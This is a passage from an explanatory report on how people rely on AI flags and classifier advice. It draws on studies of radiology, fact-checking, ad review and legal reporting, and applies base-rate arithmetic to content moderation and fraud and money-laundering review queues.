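The lay participants also decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. They recalled 83% of women after a positive verdict and 38% after a negative one, including many who could not have had cancer according to the numbers on the screen. Their decisions closely followed their probability estimates, so misjudging a flag can lead to bad decisions, at least when people have no other information.

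Radiologists at work can also read the images, and they rarely need to estimate the chance of cancer as a number. Only three of the 28 participants specialised in mammography, and much of the imaginary software was worse than anything a hospital would use. The participants' estimates also fit poorly with how radiologists behave in practice. In the study by Nishikawa and colleagues, radiologists responded to only 30% of the correct marks made by detection software. Radiologists who believed that a third of all marks showed cancer would probably respond to more of them. Reading the images, or seeing false marks for years, may lead radiologists to discount marks more than they do when they see only figures.

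### An assistant that over-predicts a rare disease

Participants in the study by von Felten and colleagues received no figures for the AI's accuracy and had to judge its advice as they went along. The 46 adults, recruited online in the United Kingdom, decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on symptoms that did not clearly point to any one disease. The instructions described colds as the most prevalent human disease, influenza as common and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

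Each participant judged 60 patients with one AI assistant and 60 with another, first alone and then with the assistant's advice. The researchers had trained one assistant on equal numbers of the three diseases. About 90% of the other assistant's training cases were dengue, so it predicted dengue far too often. Participants did not know about this difference.

| What participants did, on average | Balanced assistant | Dengue-heavy assistant |
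|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong | 58% | 75% |

Participants largely stopped following the dengue-heavy assistant, which protected them from some of its mistakes but also meant they rejected most of its correct advice. They also became worse at telling good advice from bad. With the balanced assistant, they changed wrong answers to right ones 55% of the time and abandoned right answers 42% of the time. With the dengue-heavy assistant, the figures were 12% and 25%, so they were about twice as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

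The researchers chose the cases that participants saw so that each assistant was right on exactly half of them. The difference in reliance therefore came from the pattern of mistakes. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the bias towards dengue and then discounted even the assistant's correct answers. Participants also had good reason to be suspicious, because they had just read that dengue was very rare.

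Even so, the dengue-heavy assistant changed which diseases people named. Before any advice, participants named colds and influenza about equally often and dengue less often, for roughly a quarter of patients judging by the reported odds ratios. Advice from the balanced assistant lowered the odds of naming dengue rather than a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the dengue-heavy assistant raised them by more than half.

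The effect also spread to the answers participants gave before seeing the advice. In these answers, they named dengue more and more often as they worked through the cases with the dengue-heavy assistant, and less often over time with the balanced one. An assistant whose advice people mostly reject may still make them overestimate how common a rare condition is.

Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the AI's bias reinforcing people's own base-rate neglect, though they acknowledge that anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, could explain some of it. Base-rate neglect is also hard to define in this task, because the patients came from an artificial dataset with equal numbers of the three diseases. Someone who took the instructions seriously and never chose dengue would have missed many dengue cases.

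The researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan, so its result needs a new test. Choosing among three diseases also differs from judging a yes-or-no flag. An assistant that is right half the time deserves less trust than either model would in general, since on a separate test set the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the dengue-heavy one 73%.

### Combining a prediction with one's own reading

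In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a sample of 324 patients and estimated the probability of several conditions. Sometimes they also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The study used the average opinion of five specialists who had judged the same patients as the correct answer. The radiologists recommended treatment or follow-up in 31% of their judgements, so their targets were not rare, unlike those in a moderation queue.

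For the two main types of abnormality studied, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used the readings of 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without the AI. They modelled the final judgement as

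log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(odds from own reading),

where the AI factor is the amount by which the prediction multiplies the odds. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b = d = 1. The best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologists' own reading, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen themselves, even though both came from the same X-ray.

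An invented example shows how these errors can push a reviewer's judgment in different directions. After reading post A, a moderator thinks it has a 20% chance of being a violation. On its own, the classifier's flag would multiply the odds by 18, as in the worked example. But the classifier reacted to many of the same words she did, so the flag should multiply her odds by only 3.5.

Post B looks worse to her, and she puts the chance of a violation at 50%. The classifier gives it a middling score, which on its own would triple the odds. But violations that look this bad to her usually get much higher scores, so for this post a middling score should halve her odds.

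| Moderator's estimate | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| From her own reading | 20% | 50% |
| After weighing the AI correctly | 47% | 33% |
| If she only gives the AI too little weight | 26% | 46% |
| If she only treats the AI as independent | 82% | 75% |
| If she makes both errors | 35% | 57% |

The example gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and, for simplicity, gives the moderator's own reading a full weight of 1. On post A, her two errors partly cancel. Underweighting the AI would by itself leave her estimate too low, and treating the AI as independent would by itself push it far too high. Together, the errors bring her estimate closer to the right answer than it was before she saw the flag.

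On post B, the moderator raises the estimate from 50% to 57%, when it should fall to 33%. Giving the AI little weight keeps the increase small, but the estimate still moves in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern among radiologists. When the AI's predicted probability of a condition was between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their estimates, whereas perfect reasoners would have lowered theirs on average.

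The AI's help sometimes made radiologists less accurate because they treated evidence that overlapped with their own as new. Giving the AI too little weight would not have caused this by itself, because their estimates would still have moved towards the right answer, just not far enough.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This does not fit another explanation the team considered, that radiologists simply raised their estimates whenever the AI gave a higher one, perhaps because they feared being sued for missing something. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Lack of information about the AI is not an obvious explanation either, because the radiologists had read about its performance and seen 50 example predictions before they started. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought it inaccurate.

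The weights describe the group as a whole, but individuals varied a good deal. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. The specialists' opinion is only a stand-in for the true diagnosis, but the main results held when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways.

Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI too little weight, whereas participants in the study by Branch and colleagues gave the software's verdict too much. The difference may come from the tasks, because only Agarwal's radiologists had an image to read. A reviewer could overestimate how often flags are correct when asked about flags in general, yet give a flag too little weight once she has formed her own opinion of an item. People seem more likely to over-rely on flags in the way Mikhaylova and colleagues describe when they have little information of their own or do not use it.

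### Telling people how accurate the AI is

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people use an AI better when they know how accurate it is. The 545 online participants in the United States read transcripts from a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and only one was telling the truth. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. Half of the participants learned this number before making their final choice.

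Participants with the best AI did better with its help, and followed it about as often, whether or not they knew its accuracy. Participants with the middling AI did not improve. Those who used the worst AI without knowing its accuracy followed it often enough to do worse than they had alone. Others with the worst AI, who learned that it had been right only one time in five, relied on it less and avoided this loss.

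Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how many of the AI's guesses they thought were correct. They concluded that people relied too much on the weaker AIs because they expected those AIs to be more accurate than they were. The best AI roughly met expectations, so learning its accuracy changed little. If so, disclosing accuracy matters most when an AI performs worse than its users assume. Reviewers who expect a classifier to be right most of the time could greatly overestimate its accuracy in a queue where 8.3% of flags are correct.

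Comparisons between the three AIs are less reliable, because each was paired with a different set of five transcripts. Even before seeing any advice, participants did worse than chance on the worst AI's set. The comparison between people who did and did not know an AI's accuracy is fairer, because both groups read the same transcripts.

The disclosed figure was also more useful than most organisations could provide. It gave the AI's accuracy on the same five transcripts that participants saw, each with one truthful contestant out of three. Overall accuracy is much less informative when violations are rare. In the worked example, the classifier judges 95% of all items correctly because it leaves the great majority of harmless items unflagged. A reviewer who hears that the classifier is "95% accurate" could easily conclude that 95% of its flags are correct.

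### Learning a flag's value from experience

Reviewers can also learn how reliable flags are by finding out which ones were correct. In Wiczorek and Meyer's quality-check experiment, students who got feedback after every decision gave the aids nearly the right weight on average. But half of the products in that experiment were faulty, and few reviewers get such complete feedback. Mikhaylova and colleagues point out that for some judgements, nobody ever finds out the correct answer, or it becomes clear only over a long series of similar cases.

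The worked example can illustrate the effect of incomplete feedback, but not how real reviewers would respond to it. Suppose a reviewer learns the true answer for 20 randomly chosen flags. With a precision of 8.3%, there is an 18% chance that none of the 20 is correct, which might convince her that flags are worthless. There is also an 8% chance that at least four are correct, which would suggest a precision of 20% or more. Even after 300 random checks, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. A team that pooled its results would learn much faster than a reviewer relying on her own cases.

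Late feedback describes the queue as it used to be. If the base rate fell from 0.5% to 0.25% and the classifier stayed the same, precision would drop from 8.3% to 4.3%. If the organisation instead raised the threshold as in the earlier example, precision would rise to 30%. In either case, a reviewer who learned the outcomes months later would still expect the old precision.

Reviewers who get feedback only on the flags they uphold get a biased picture of how accurate flags are, even when they get plenty of feedback. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example upholds the 880 flags on items that look suspect to her, assuming again that her errors are independent of the classifier's. About 43% of those flags are correct. If she takes this as the precision of flags in general, she overestimates it fivefold, because the figure also reflects her skill in choosing which flags to uphold. She never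 learns about the 67 or 68 violations among the flags she dismissed.

Such feedback also makes a reviewer look better when she is stricter about upholding flags. If she adopted the criterion that maximises accuracy, about 78% of her upheld flags would be correct instead of 43%. But the number of flagged violations she dismissed would triple to about 204, and none of them would appear in her feedback.

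A reviewer who sees only flagged items never sees the violations the classifier misses. Even with perfect feedback on every flag, she could not learn whether the classifier misses a tenth of violations or half of them. If she later moved to a queue with both flagged and unflagged items, her experience would not help her judge how far to trust the absence of a flag.

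## What do the findings mean for content moderation?

Posts reach a content moderator by several routes, and the share of posts that violate the rules differs by route. A flag therefore deserves more weight in some queues than in others, regardless of the moderator's skill.

### How posts reach a moderator

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes content moderation on Facebook in the European Union in the first half of 2025. Rate limits stop accounts that act too fast to be human. Matching software compares new posts with known violations and usually removes close copies. AI models estimate whether other posts break a rule, then leave each post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Reviewers check both posts that software picked and posts that users reported. Severe violations, fast-spreading posts and likely violations get priority.

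Depending on the region, Meta's reviewers may see slurs and references to dangerous organisations highlighted, along with definitions of certain words. A highlight marks a place within a post as well as the post itself, so it could lead reviewers to stop searching early, as a box on a mammogram can. Reviewers label a violating post with the policy it breaks, and Meta trains its models on those labels.

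Software made 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in that half-year, but its share varied widely with the rule the post broke. It made 99% of the removals for spam, 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. People made most of the removals in the last two categories, where a decision often depends on context.

Users can also report posts for human review. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, lets anyone notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. Facebook received about 654,000 such notices from users in the same period. According to Meta, people reviewed all of them except duplicates, and about 19% led to a removal or restriction. Notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have approved, led to removal 79% of the time. That figure excludes 339 notices that Meta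 could not assign to Facebook or Instagram because of a technical fault. None of them led to removal, and including them all would lower the share to 43%.

The third route is a complaint about an earlier decision. When users reported an ordinary Facebook post and then objected to the decision to leave it up, Meta removed the post in 10% of cases. For advertisements and other business content, it did so in 0.3% of cases.

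These percentages reflect Meta's own verdicts, so they are only rough estimates of the true base rates, but they suggest that base rates can differ greatly between queues. For a reviewer as skilled as the one in the worked example, the criterion that maximises accuracy would be about 0.1 at a base rate of 43% and about 2.6 at 0.3%. A moderator who used the same criterion in both queues would make many avoidable mistakes in at least one of them.

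### Speed and accuracy targets

Meta regularly audits random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers against its own expectations. It also reports that its median time to act was 9.2 hours after a notice of illegal content and, for Facebook and Instagram together, 0.9 hours after a complaint about a decision. These figures do not show how long a person looks at each post. But if a queue grows and the staff does not, reviewers can keep the wait short only by spending less time on each item.

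An accuracy target can backfire when violations are rare. In the worked example's flag-only queue, the careful reviewer would miss a 90% target, while a colleague who dismissed every flag unread would meet it. The careful reviewer could meet the target by requiring stronger evidence before upholding a flag, but she would then catch fewer violations. A speed target would also encourage her to dismiss more flags, because dismissing a flag without reading the post takes the least time.

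### What the published percentages measure

Platforms and regulators publish many percentages that look like error rates but have different denominators. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) cover its services worldwide. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) adds up appeals across platforms in the European Union. The trade publication Global Dating Insights summarises TikTok's report on the second half of 2025.

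| Figure | Value | Percentage of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content on Facebook, end of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Not stated, probably views | Meta |
| Content removed wrongly from Facebook and Instagram, third quarter of 2025 | under 0.1% | All content produced | Meta |
| Correct removals on Facebook, same quarter | over 90% | All removals | Meta |
| Automated actions later reversed on Facebook and Instagram in the EU, first half of 2025 | 4.1% | All automated actions | Meta |
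| Posts restored after a complaint on Facebook in the EU, same period | 35% | Complaints about removed posts | Meta |
| Platform decisions reversed on internal appeal in the EU, over two years | 30% | Decisions that users appealed | European Commission |
| Automated TikTok decisions confirmed as correct, second half of 2025 | 97.6% | Automated decisions | Global Dating Insights |

Meta has usually defined prevalence as the share of views that go to violating content. This measure weights each violation by its views, so it is not the base rate of violations among posts. It is also not the base rate in a review queue, where violations are more common because classifiers and user reports have already selected for them.

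Meta estimates that about one in ten of its removals was wrong. Wrongful removals are a much smaller share of all content, which includes hundreds of billions of posts and other items. Even so, if the total were 200 billion, a 0.1% share would be 200 million wrongful removals.

Even that last figure does not give the precision of the flags a reviewer sees, because it leaves out the flags she dismisses. A platform could report that 90% of its removals were correct even if most of the flags its reviewers saw were false and they dismissed them.

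Meta also reports, by language, how often it restored posts that software had removed from Facebook. The rate ranges from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with 10.7% for English, 18.5% for German and 23.1% for Italian. All 24 languages are above the overall rate of 4.1%, probably because the overall rate also covers accounts, and Facebook's software closed more than 100 million of those. The differences between languages could reflect how accurate the software is in each one or how often its speakers appeal.

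Comparing platforms is harder still. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports that eight large platforms had to publish in a common format, covering the second half of 2025. It also examined the 630 million records of individual decisions that the platforms had sent to the Commission's public database. Every platform's data had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their database records.

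### Why reversals on appeal do not measure precision

Meta restored 786,000 ordinary Facebook posts after complaints in the first half of 2025. That is 35% of the 2.25 million complaints about removed posts and 3.3% of all removals in that period. Some of the complaints concerned earlier removals. Neither percentage measures the share of removals that were wrong.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the people whose posts it wrongly removed appeal, as do 8% of the others, for a total of 122 appeals. Among the appealed posts, reviewers restore 90% of those wrongly removed and, by mistake, 10% of the rest. They reverse about 52 decisions, which is 43% of the appeals and 5% of the removals. Neither percentage matches the platform's actual error rate of 10%.

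If the platform then made appealing easier, and 16% of the people whose posts were rightly removed appealed, the share of successful appeals would fall to 31%, but precision would still be 90%. Ease of appeal is a real concern. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission has provisionally found that Meta's procedures for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions do not comply with the Act.

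Meta treats the rate of reversed automated actions as only an approximate indicator of accuracy. It warns that some restored posts were not removed by mistake, and that some mistakes never lead to a restoration.

The independent bodies that settle disputes under the Act see an even more selective group of cases. According to the European Commission, they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of those they closed. A reversal can also correct a platform's failure to remove content, since one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes about potentially violating content that was left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

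Article 20 of the Act requires platforms to decide internal complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The rule applies only to complaints, so a platform may still remove the original post without human review. It also seems to allow software to propose a decision for a person to approve. That person could show the same automation bias as the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions, and the complaint would then get less independent scrutiny than the user might expect.

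### Fact-checking with an AI's estimate

The experiments closest to moderation involve people judging text or video with an AI's help. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked American adults recruited online whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could also search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, had a chance to win more, and learned the truth after every statement. About 65% of the statements were true, so neither answer was rare.

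In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate on screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). But they would have done better to follow it when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. When it gave 50%, which is no better than a guess, they were right 62% of the time.

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true.

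The second stage used these results to compare five ways of dividing the work. New participants judged eight statements under each.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with only a low, middle or high estimate | 72.5% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

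Accuracy improved when the AI decided the cases it was confident about. Showing people its estimates on the remaining cases added almost nothing, because an estimate near 50% contains little information.

Agarwal and colleagues then examined whether people under-responded to the AI because they thought too little of it or too much of their own knowledge. They compared answers given with and without AI help, assuming that everyone combined the evidence by the same rule. They concluded that people gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but trusted their own information too much. For example, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. The reduced effort made people's own information only slightly less precise. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

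The earlier chest X-ray study, by some of the same researchers, found instead that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so it is hard to predict which mistake a moderator would make. A moderator also reads the same words as the classifier, whereas the fact-checkers could look things up and made judgements that correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's.

The experiment's cut-offs for automation can't be applied to moderation unchanged, because they give both kinds of error equal weight. If a reliable classifier gives a post a 20% chance of being a violation, the post is probably harmless. But if missing a violation is ten times as bad as wrongly removing a post, removal is justified at any chance above 9.1%, so this post deserves a careful reading. If low scores make moderators read faster, as confident estimates did with the fact-checkers, posts like this may get less attention than they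 need.

### Reviewing advertisements with AI findings on screen

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) is a study of employees at the company Anoki who checked AI-generated video advertisements. Several AI models looked for problems such as a product that did not match its catalogue photos, a mispronounced word or an unsupported claim. Five reviewers checked 120 advertisements, divided into 562 scenes. They had to accept or reject every AI finding and could add problems the AI had missed.

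Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products. In a different set of 120 scenes, the AI flagged 56 (47%), and people who had not seen its output judged only 26 of those defective, a precision of 46%. The gap between 75% and 46% suggests over-reliance, although Agarwaal and colleagues point out that defects were probably more common among the reviewed scenes, 70% of which the AI flagged.

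On the blind-labelled scenes, the AI caught 26 of the 29 defects and wrongly flagged 30 of the 91 good scenes. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, flagging 70% of scenes in the review would mean that about 65% were defective. About 84% of the AI's flags would then have been correct, and reviewers would have accepted too few findings.

However, two reviewers later watched 60 of the same advertisements without the AI's findings and marked the product as wrong in only 26% of scenes on average. If that was the true base rate and the AI still caught 90% of defects, about 33% of its findings in the review were correct, and reviewers accepted far too many of them. Nobody labelled the reviewed scenes blind, so we can't tell from the data which account is closer to the truth.

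The findings changed what people marked. With the findings on screen, most reviewers agreed that the product was wrong in 58% of the scenes in those 60 advertisements, more than twice the share marked without them. One reviewer who reviewed these advertisements with and without the findings, two weeks apart, marked 57% of scenes with them and 19% without. Even in the slower reviews without findings, people marked far fewer scenes than they did with them.

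When this reviewer worked without the AI's findings, the share of scenes they marked also fell, from 25% in the first 20 advertisements to 12% in the last 20, and their median review time dropped from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. There was no such decline when they had the findings. The AI may have kept the reviewer attentive, or the reviewer may have kept agreeing with it without looking closely.

However, reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 pronunciation flags. They also noticed many script problems that the AI had missed, so they did not always assume a script was fine when the AI had not flagged it. The portal included a question about the script whether or not the AI had flagged anything, which probably helped them notice these problems.

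The study comes from the company that makes the advertisements and the review system, and only one reviewer saw the same material both ways. Product defects were also common in the study, while violations are rare in many moderation queues.

### Choosing a legal category for a post

A moderator must often decide which rule a post breaks as well as whether it breaks one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI advice affects this choice when ordinary users report illegal content. The 450 participants, recruited online in Germany, each saw a feed of 12 invented posts, two of which were illegal under German criminal law. One group reported posts without AI, another saw a single suggested legal category with a short reason, and the third saw arguments for and against several categories. Each participant with AI help received correct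 advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other.

| AI advice | Correct category with one suggestion | Correct category with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87% | 82% |
| Wrong | 46% | 74% |

When the AI was wrong, people did much better if they had seen arguments for several categories. The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. Wrong suggestions did the most harm when they named a closely related offence, such as incitement instead of hate speech, and the least when they were plainly irrelevant. This fits the finding that radiologists often followed ratings that were off by one category.

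If these percentages hold, the AI would have to be right more than about 86% of the time for a single suggestion to produce more correct choices. This assumes that people would react to each suggestion the same way whatever the AI's overall accuracy. The arguments also took longer to use, a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 for a single correct suggestion.

Better choices of category did not lead to milder decisions. When the wrong advice named an overly broad offence, 92% of people who saw the arguments chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference could be due to chance. The arguments also did not improve the reasons people wrote for their reports.

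Sekwenz and colleagues excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, so their experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. No participant in this study, the fact-checking experiment or the ad-review study was a professional social media moderator. Training and long practice could make moderators better at spotting wrong advice, but experience only partly protected the radiologists in earlier experiments against it.

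### How moderation differs from the laboratory

No test can settle whether a post is harassment in the way that a biopsy can show whether a mammogram missed a cancer. The answer depends on how the platform has written its rule and how reviewers read it. Meta reported that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025 because it had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The new training changed how reviewers labelled the samples that Meta uses to measure prevalence, so the measured base rate rose even though users may not have posted more of this content.

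The same problem affects measures of a moderator's accuracy. If an auditor and a moderator disagree about a borderline joke, one of them may be wrong, or the rule may be unclear. The ad reviewers agreed well about which scenes to replace but poorly about which scripts had problems, even when they could see the same AI findings. Moderators who judge borderline posts with little feedback also work under the conditions in which people seem most likely to widen a category as clear examples become rare.

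Flags can also become less reliable without warning. Meta reports that a software bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. While such a bug lasted, a reviewer who had learned from experience how far to trust the flags could have trusted them far too much.

Most laboratory targets are also harmless to look at, so the visual search experiments cannot show how distress, or the wish to look away, affects what a moderator notices. A moderator's targets may include beheadings or child abuse, and a classifier concentrates them in her queue. In 500 random posts from the worked example's stream, she would see two or three violations on average, but in 500 items from the flag-only queue she would see about 40. The higher base rate should reduce the low-prevalence effect, but it also exposes her to more of the content that can harm her. Meta says its contractors must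 offer psychological support.

### Meta's move to language models

In 2026, Meta began to replace much of its human review with large language models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a report in the *Financial Times*, says the models had already taken over about half of the moderation requests that people used to handle. Meta planned to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The company says the models made 13% fewer enforcement errors than people in tests since March and caught 10% more violations.

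Employees object that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that such a fast rollout needs more oversight. The change has also led to job losses, especially among contractors. It could reportedly save Meta billions of dollars a year, though the company disputes that cost is the reason.

Meta's figures are consistent with the employees' account. Both percentages are relative to human performance, so they don't show the number of errors or the base rate in the tests. In the worked example's flag-only queue, the reviewer misses 67.5 violations and wrongly upholds 497.5 flags, for a total of 565 errors. A model that caught 10% more violations and made 13% fewer total errors would miss about 29 violations and wrongly uphold about 462 flags. This would match both of Meta's claims but reduce wrongful removals by only 7%.

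According to The Decoder, the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions. They may therefore repeat some of the reviewers' mistakes, such as missing rare violations. Meta has also started using AI to help measure how common violating content is. If similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, violations they cannot recognise could stay up and also be missing from the published prevalence figures.

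### What people review once software takes the clear cases

Meta plans to automate the easier work and concentrate human expertise on the most sensitive and difficult areas, according to its third-quarter report. Other platforms already rely on people for only a small share of removals. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), an article in an e-commerce newsletter, reports that in the European Union, software removed 94.1% of the violating uploads on TikTok in the first half of 2026 without human review, and that the number of moderators there had fallen to 3,738, from 6,354 in October 2024.

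Automation changes both how common violations are in the remaining queue and how hard they are to judge. Suppose that 300 of the 450 violations in the worked example's flag-only queue are clear and 150 are borderline. The reviewer catches 95% of the clear violations and 65% of the borderline ones, which gives her usual average of 85%. Of the 4,975 harmless items, 3,975 are clearly harmless and 1,000 are borderline. She wrongly upholds flags on 5% of the clearly harmless items and 30% of the borderline ones, or about 10% overall. Suppose also, generously, that the software makes no mistakes on the clear cases.

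| What the software decides | Items left for the reviewer | Base rate | Her hit rate | Her false-alarm rate | Share of her removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,425 | 8.3% | 85% | 10% | 43% |
| Clear violations | 5,125 | 2.9% | 65% | 10% | 16% |
| Clearly harmless items | 1,450 | 31% | 85% | 30% | 56% |
| Both | 1,150 | 13% | 65% | 30% | 25% |

When automation removes only the clear violations, those left for the reviewer are rarer and harder to recognise. When it clears only the plainly harmless posts, violations make up a larger share of the reviewer's queue, but the harmless posts that remain are the ones that look most suspicious. Automating both raises the share of violations in the queue from 8.3% to 13%. It also lowers the reviewer's discriminability (d′), which measures how well they tell violations from harmless posts, from 2.3 to 0.9, even though their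 skill on each kind of item has not changed.

If software handled both kinds of clear case, her overall accuracy would drop from about 90% to 69%. But she and the software together would do better than before, catching about 398 violations instead of 383 and wrongly removing 300 harmless items instead of about 499. An organisation that kept its old accuracy target would penalise her even though its moderation had improved.

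The table's figures also hold only if she keeps judging each kind of item the same way. If the software removed only the clear violations, the drop in the base rate from 8.3% to 2.9% could make her less willing to call a post a violation or cause her to search less thoroughly, and she would then miss more than the table shows. Clear cases may also help a reviewer remember what a rule covers. Without them, she would judge borderline posts mainly against other borderline posts.

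## What do the findings mean for fraud review?

Fraud reviewers include analysts at online shops who decide whether card payments should go through, bank employees who decide whether customers' transfers look like money laundering, and caseworkers and border guards who decide whether claims or identity documents are genuine. The arithmetic of flags is the same as in moderation, but mistakes harm different people in different ways, and reviewers often never find out which of their decisions were wrong.

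### Three queues and their costs

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the card-payment queue of a large online merchant. A model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. Software approves purchases that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the purchases in between, 15% of which are fraudulent, plus a few others that the merchant's own rules pick out. They see the addresses, items, device and card history. They can approve or reject the purchase, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

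After consulting the analysts, the researchers assumed that a missed fraud costs the merchant three times the value of the purchase, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge to the card processor and may attract more fraud. They put the cost of wrongly rejecting an honest purchase at 0.8 times its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future sales worth three times as much. A missed fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as a false alarm. By the cost rule given earlier, the analyst should reject a purchase when the chance of fraud exceeds 0.8/3.8, or 21%. The average purchase in the queue has a 15% chance of being fraudulent, so an analyst with no time to review it should approve it.

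A money-laundering alert usually doesn't stop a transaction. A generalist clears the obvious false alarms, a specialist investigates the rest, and the bank sends the authorities a suspicious activity report if the suspicion remains. A false alarm mostly wastes staff time, while a missed case can bring the bank severe penalties, so banks have good reason to report when in doubt. Customers can still suffer. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer told the US Senate in 2018 that compliance costs and the fear of penalties were driving banks out of regions and businesses that regulators consider risky.

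In benefit and identity checks, a false alarm mainly harms the person under review. An eligible family may go without food assistance, or an honest claimant may be accused of fraud.

| Queue | Cost of a missed target | Cost of a false alarm | Mistakes that tend to come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Lost goods, surcharges, more fraud | A lost sale, perhaps a lost customer | Missed frauds, when the cardholder disputes the charge |
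| Money laundering | Penalties for the bank, and the crime continues | Staff time, a needless report | Few of either kind |
| Benefit claims | Public money | An eligible person goes without | False alarms, if the claimant appeals |
| Identity checks | An impostor gets through | Delay for an honest person | False alarms, when the person produces other proof |

### How many money-laundering alerts are false?

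People in the industry often say that over 90% of money-laundering alerts are false. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post by Furst on a software vendor's blog, attributes a figure of 90 to 95% to the consultancy PwC. FF News reports on a paper from another vendor, NetGuardians, which quotes the consultancy McKinsey as saying "more than 90%" for most banks. Neither source gives data or a method, and we found no primary study behind the claim.

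Two industry surveys are the closest thing to data. EY (2018), another consultancy, interviewed compliance leaders at banks in late 2017, mostly about their European operations, and asked what happened to their alerts.

| What happened to the alert | Retail banking | Corporate banking | Wealth management | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led to a suspicious activity report | 14% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
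| Worth investigating, but no report | 9.1% | 10% | 14% | 6.2% |
| Caused by a data error | 1.1% | 15% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Dismissed at the first check | 75.7% | 69% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

If every alert without a report counts as false, the popular claim holds for three of the four sectors but slightly overstates the problem in retail banking, where 86% of alerts were false. About 23% of retail banking alerts were useful if that includes every alert that deserved an investigation.

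*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an American bank lobby, found a lower yield. In 2017 the participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about four per hundred alerts. This ratio does not measure precision either, because one report can draw on several alerts and some reports begin with a tip from staff.

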